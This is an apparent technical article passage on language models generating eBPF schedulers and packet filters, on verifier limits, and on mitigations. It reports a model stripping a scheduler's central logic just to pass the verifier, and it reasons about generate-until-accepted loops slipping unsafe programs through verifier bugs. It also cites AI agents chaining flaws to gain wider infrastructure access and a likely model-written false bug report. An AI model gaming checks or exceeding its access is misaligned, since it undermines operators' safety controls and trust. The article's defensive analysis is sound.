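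Starovoitov wants most of these errors to disappear. In his view, the verifier both finds programmers' mistakes and protects the kernel, and the Rust compiler could do the first job outside the kernel, where feedback is fast. Any ordinary Rust program that compiles should then pass the verifier, which would add run-time checks where it can't determine whether an operation is safe. He promised that within a few months "there will be no fighting the verifier anymore" for Rust programmers. The new error reports arrived three months after the talk, but they cover only selected failures.

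### Schedulers and detectors

Some models already write much larger eBPF programs, including schedulers. Linux's sched_ext framework lets an eBPF program decide which task runs next and on which processor. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) reports that a model without special support took 33 minutes and $6 to write a basic scheduler, and that the resulting code often made the machine slower.

*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 more structure. The system first measures a workload under Linux's standard scheduler. The model then writes a plan and fills in four files of a fixed project, and the system compiles, loads and benchmarks the result. The model repairs the code after a compiler or verifier error and writes a new plan if performance is poor. If several repairs in a row make things worse, the system returns to an earlier version and tells the model which approach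 failed.

For a selection of cases, the paper lists how 69 attempts ended:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Compiler or verifier error | 12 (17%) |
| Ran, but missed the performance target | 33 (48%) |
| Met the target | 24 (35%) |

The real success rate may be lower, because the researchers counted a successful run for any case that had one. Across 120 combinations of machine, workload and background load, the finished schedulers improved the main measure by 26.5% on average. In one comparison, with the Redis database competing for processor time, two schedulers written by people did better.

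A language model also wrote the vulnerability detectors that Fastabend and colleagues tested for shirudo. The verifier rejected 7% of them, while 18% failed because the kernel module they needed was missing. For both the schedulers and the detectors, the verifier stopped fewer attempts than other problems did.

### Accepted but wrong

If the verifier, the JIT compiler and the helpers are all correct, an accepted program can't corrupt the kernel's memory. It may still do the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to write `count_ports`, gets several rejections for the variable header length, and settles on this simpler version:

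```c
    if (data + 38 > end)
        return XDP_PASS;
    if (data[12] != 0x08 || data[13] != 0x00 || data[23] != 6)
        return XDP_DROP;               /* not TCP over IPv4 */

    __u32 port = data[36] << 8 | data[37];
```

The map lookup follows as before. The verifier accepts this program, because one test covers every read and `XDP_DROP` is a permitted return value. But the program now has two serious bugs:

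- It discards everything except TCP over IPv4. This includes name lookups over UDP, all IPv6 traffic, and the ARP messages by which machines on a local network find each other. The machine would soon be unreachable.
- It assumes a 20-byte IPv4 header. If a packet has a longer one, the program reads two bytes of header options as the port and increments the wrong counter.

A test with one ordinary TCP packet would reveal neither bug. Linux can run a loaded XDP program on a packet that the tester supplies and return the program's decision, so a better set of tests is easy to run, but the tester still has to think to include an ARP packet and a packet with header options.

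In the repair study, when the models were given the raw log, more than half of the repairs that the verifier accepted failed the tests. Of GLM 5.2's first attempts, 64 loaded and 36 of those failed. For Qwen3.6 27B, 53 loaded and 31 of those failed. With the bpfix report, the share of accepted repairs that failed was still 45% for GLM 5.2 and 41% for Qwen3.6.

Zhang and colleagues report that a model may remove a scheduler's central logic just to satisfy the verifier, though they don't say how often this happens. A model asked to speed up one application may also starve all the others. The sched_ext framework can remove a scheduler that leaves tasks waiting too long, but it doesn't act on shorter delays. The researchers therefore accept a scheduler only if the background work keeps a required fraction of its speed.

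The verifier also doesn't stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. A packet counter could copy the contents of every packet into a map for an application to collect, with each read and write within bounds. To prevent this, an administrator has to review the code or withhold the permissions it needs. An operator's signature is useful only if someone reviewed the program before signing it.

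Long generated code is harder to review. A model could also write a script for an interpreter built with BPF Capsule, and the verifier would never examine the script.

### When a generator keeps trying

If a language model generates programs until the verifier accepts one, the process selects for programs that pass the verifier, whether or not they are safe. Most accepted programs are safe, but an unsafe one can get through if it happens to trigger a bug in the verifier. A model that makes thousands of attempts, guided by the verifier's log, might therefore find such a bug without anyone intending an attack.

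A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt produces a safe program that the verifier accepts, and *u* the chance that it produces an unsafe program that the verifier accepts by mistake. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first accepted program is unsafe is

*u* / (*s* + *u*).

Nobody knows *u*, so take 1 in 100,000 as an illustration:

| Task | *s* | Chance that the first accepted program is unsafe |
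|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Hard | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Impossible within the rules | 0 | certain |

In the last case, most short loops fail. But a loop of 10,000 attempts would end with an unsafe program about 10% of the time, and a loop of 100,000 attempts about 63% of the time. The danger therefore arises when the model can't solve a task properly but is allowed many attempts. Feedback can change both *s* and *u*. A message about a missing bounds check usually leads the model to add one, which raises *s*. Feedback could also push the model towards unusual code that the verifier analyses badly, which would raise *u*.

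This argument is an inference. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model's repair loop ends with the verifier accepting an unsafe program, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Many known verifier bugs can be triggered only by unusual programs. For example, a model writing a packet counter is unlikely to produce the odd sequence of comparisons that triggers CVE-2020-8835.

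An ordinary programming mistake can trigger other verifier bugs. For example, the program in Dwivedi's test writes through an old packet pointer. On a kernel without the fix for CVE-2024-58098, the verifier accepts that kind of program, so the loop would end there without returning an error message to the model.

Evidence from outside eBPF also suggests that models find gaps in their restrictions. Fastabend and colleagues quote a technical report on the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents chained several previously unknown flaws to gain more access to surrounding infrastructure.

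An operator can reduce the risk by running the loop on an up-to-date kernel, limiting the number of attempts and passing hard tasks to a person. A second analyser such as PREVAIL could also check the final program, provided that its error messages never go back to the model, which could otherwise adapt its code to the analyser's weaknesses. Both analysers might still share a mistaken description of a helper. Starovoitov's plan would also help, since a higher *s* means fewer attempts, but it relies on new run-time checks that could have errors of their own.

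### Models and bug reports

A model that can write unusual eBPF programs could also help developers find the verifier's errors before attackers do. So far, syzbot uses a model for a more limited task, selecting which proposed kernel patches are worth fuzzing. In June 2026, the model selected a change to the verifier's checks on jumps and identified the function for the fuzzer to focus on.

Models also make it easy to write convincing reports of bugs that may not exist. In July 2025, someone using the name Van1sh reported eleven eBPF vulnerabilities to the kernel's security team and to a private mailing list for Linux distributions. Solar Designer (2025) published the summaries two weeks later in *Linux kernel*. Van1sh claimed to have found errors in state pruning, helpers, the JIT compiler and speculative execution, where researchers had found real bugs before. Van1sh also claimed to have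 working exploits with success rates of 52% to 95%, but the exploits did not reach the distributions' list.

In September, the eBPF maintainers concluded that none of the reported problems was a security issue and made no fixes. Solar Designer then suspected that a language model had written the report. One sign was that the section for severity scores of 8.5 and above included a 7.5 and an 8.2, although other parts of the report were suspiciously precise. He added that limited use of a model doesn't show bad faith, and he thought that some similar bugs probably still existed.

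Maintainers can test a claim about the verifier more easily than many other security claims. The reporter has to supply a program that the verifier accepts and that then breaks one of the rules. A maintainer can test that program by loading it in a virtual machine, without judging how well the report reads. This helps reviewers, who have little time to spare. According to Alden, a follow-up session at the 2026 summit discussed the large number of patches already waiting for review in the BPF subsystem.

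### WebAssembly and virtual machines

Generated code can also run outside the kernel, for example in WebAssembly, a bytecode format for running programs in a sandbox inside a browser or another application. The runtime checks the types in a module before it starts, gives the module its own block of memory, and confines every ordinary memory access to that block. The module can call only the functions that the host application provides. A compiler can translate ordinary code into a valid module without proving each access safe, so the runtime would reject few generated programs at load time. Mistakes in the code would show up later, when the module stops with an error or damages its own data. The host also has to set a time limit, since a module may loop forever.

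A virtual machine goes further and gives the generated code its own operating system. The code can be in any language and use any instruction, and the host can stop it at any time, but a virtual machine needs more memory and takes longer to start.

An error in the WebAssembly runtime usually exposes one application, and an error in the hypervisor can expose the host, whereas an error in the eBPF verifier exposes the kernel directly. But neither alternative can easily replace `count_ports`, which sees each packet in the network driver. The kernel would have to pass every packet to the sandbox, and Mogul and colleagues put filters into the kernel to avoid the overhead of that transfer. A WebAssembly packet filter could also discard all ARP traffic, as the faulty eBPF version does.

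Developers can load and test each of the model's attempts at an eBPF program in a disposable virtual machine, where an unsafe program that the verifier accepts can crash only that machine's kernel. They can also test the final version there with unusual packets and a memory checker before loading it on a real server.
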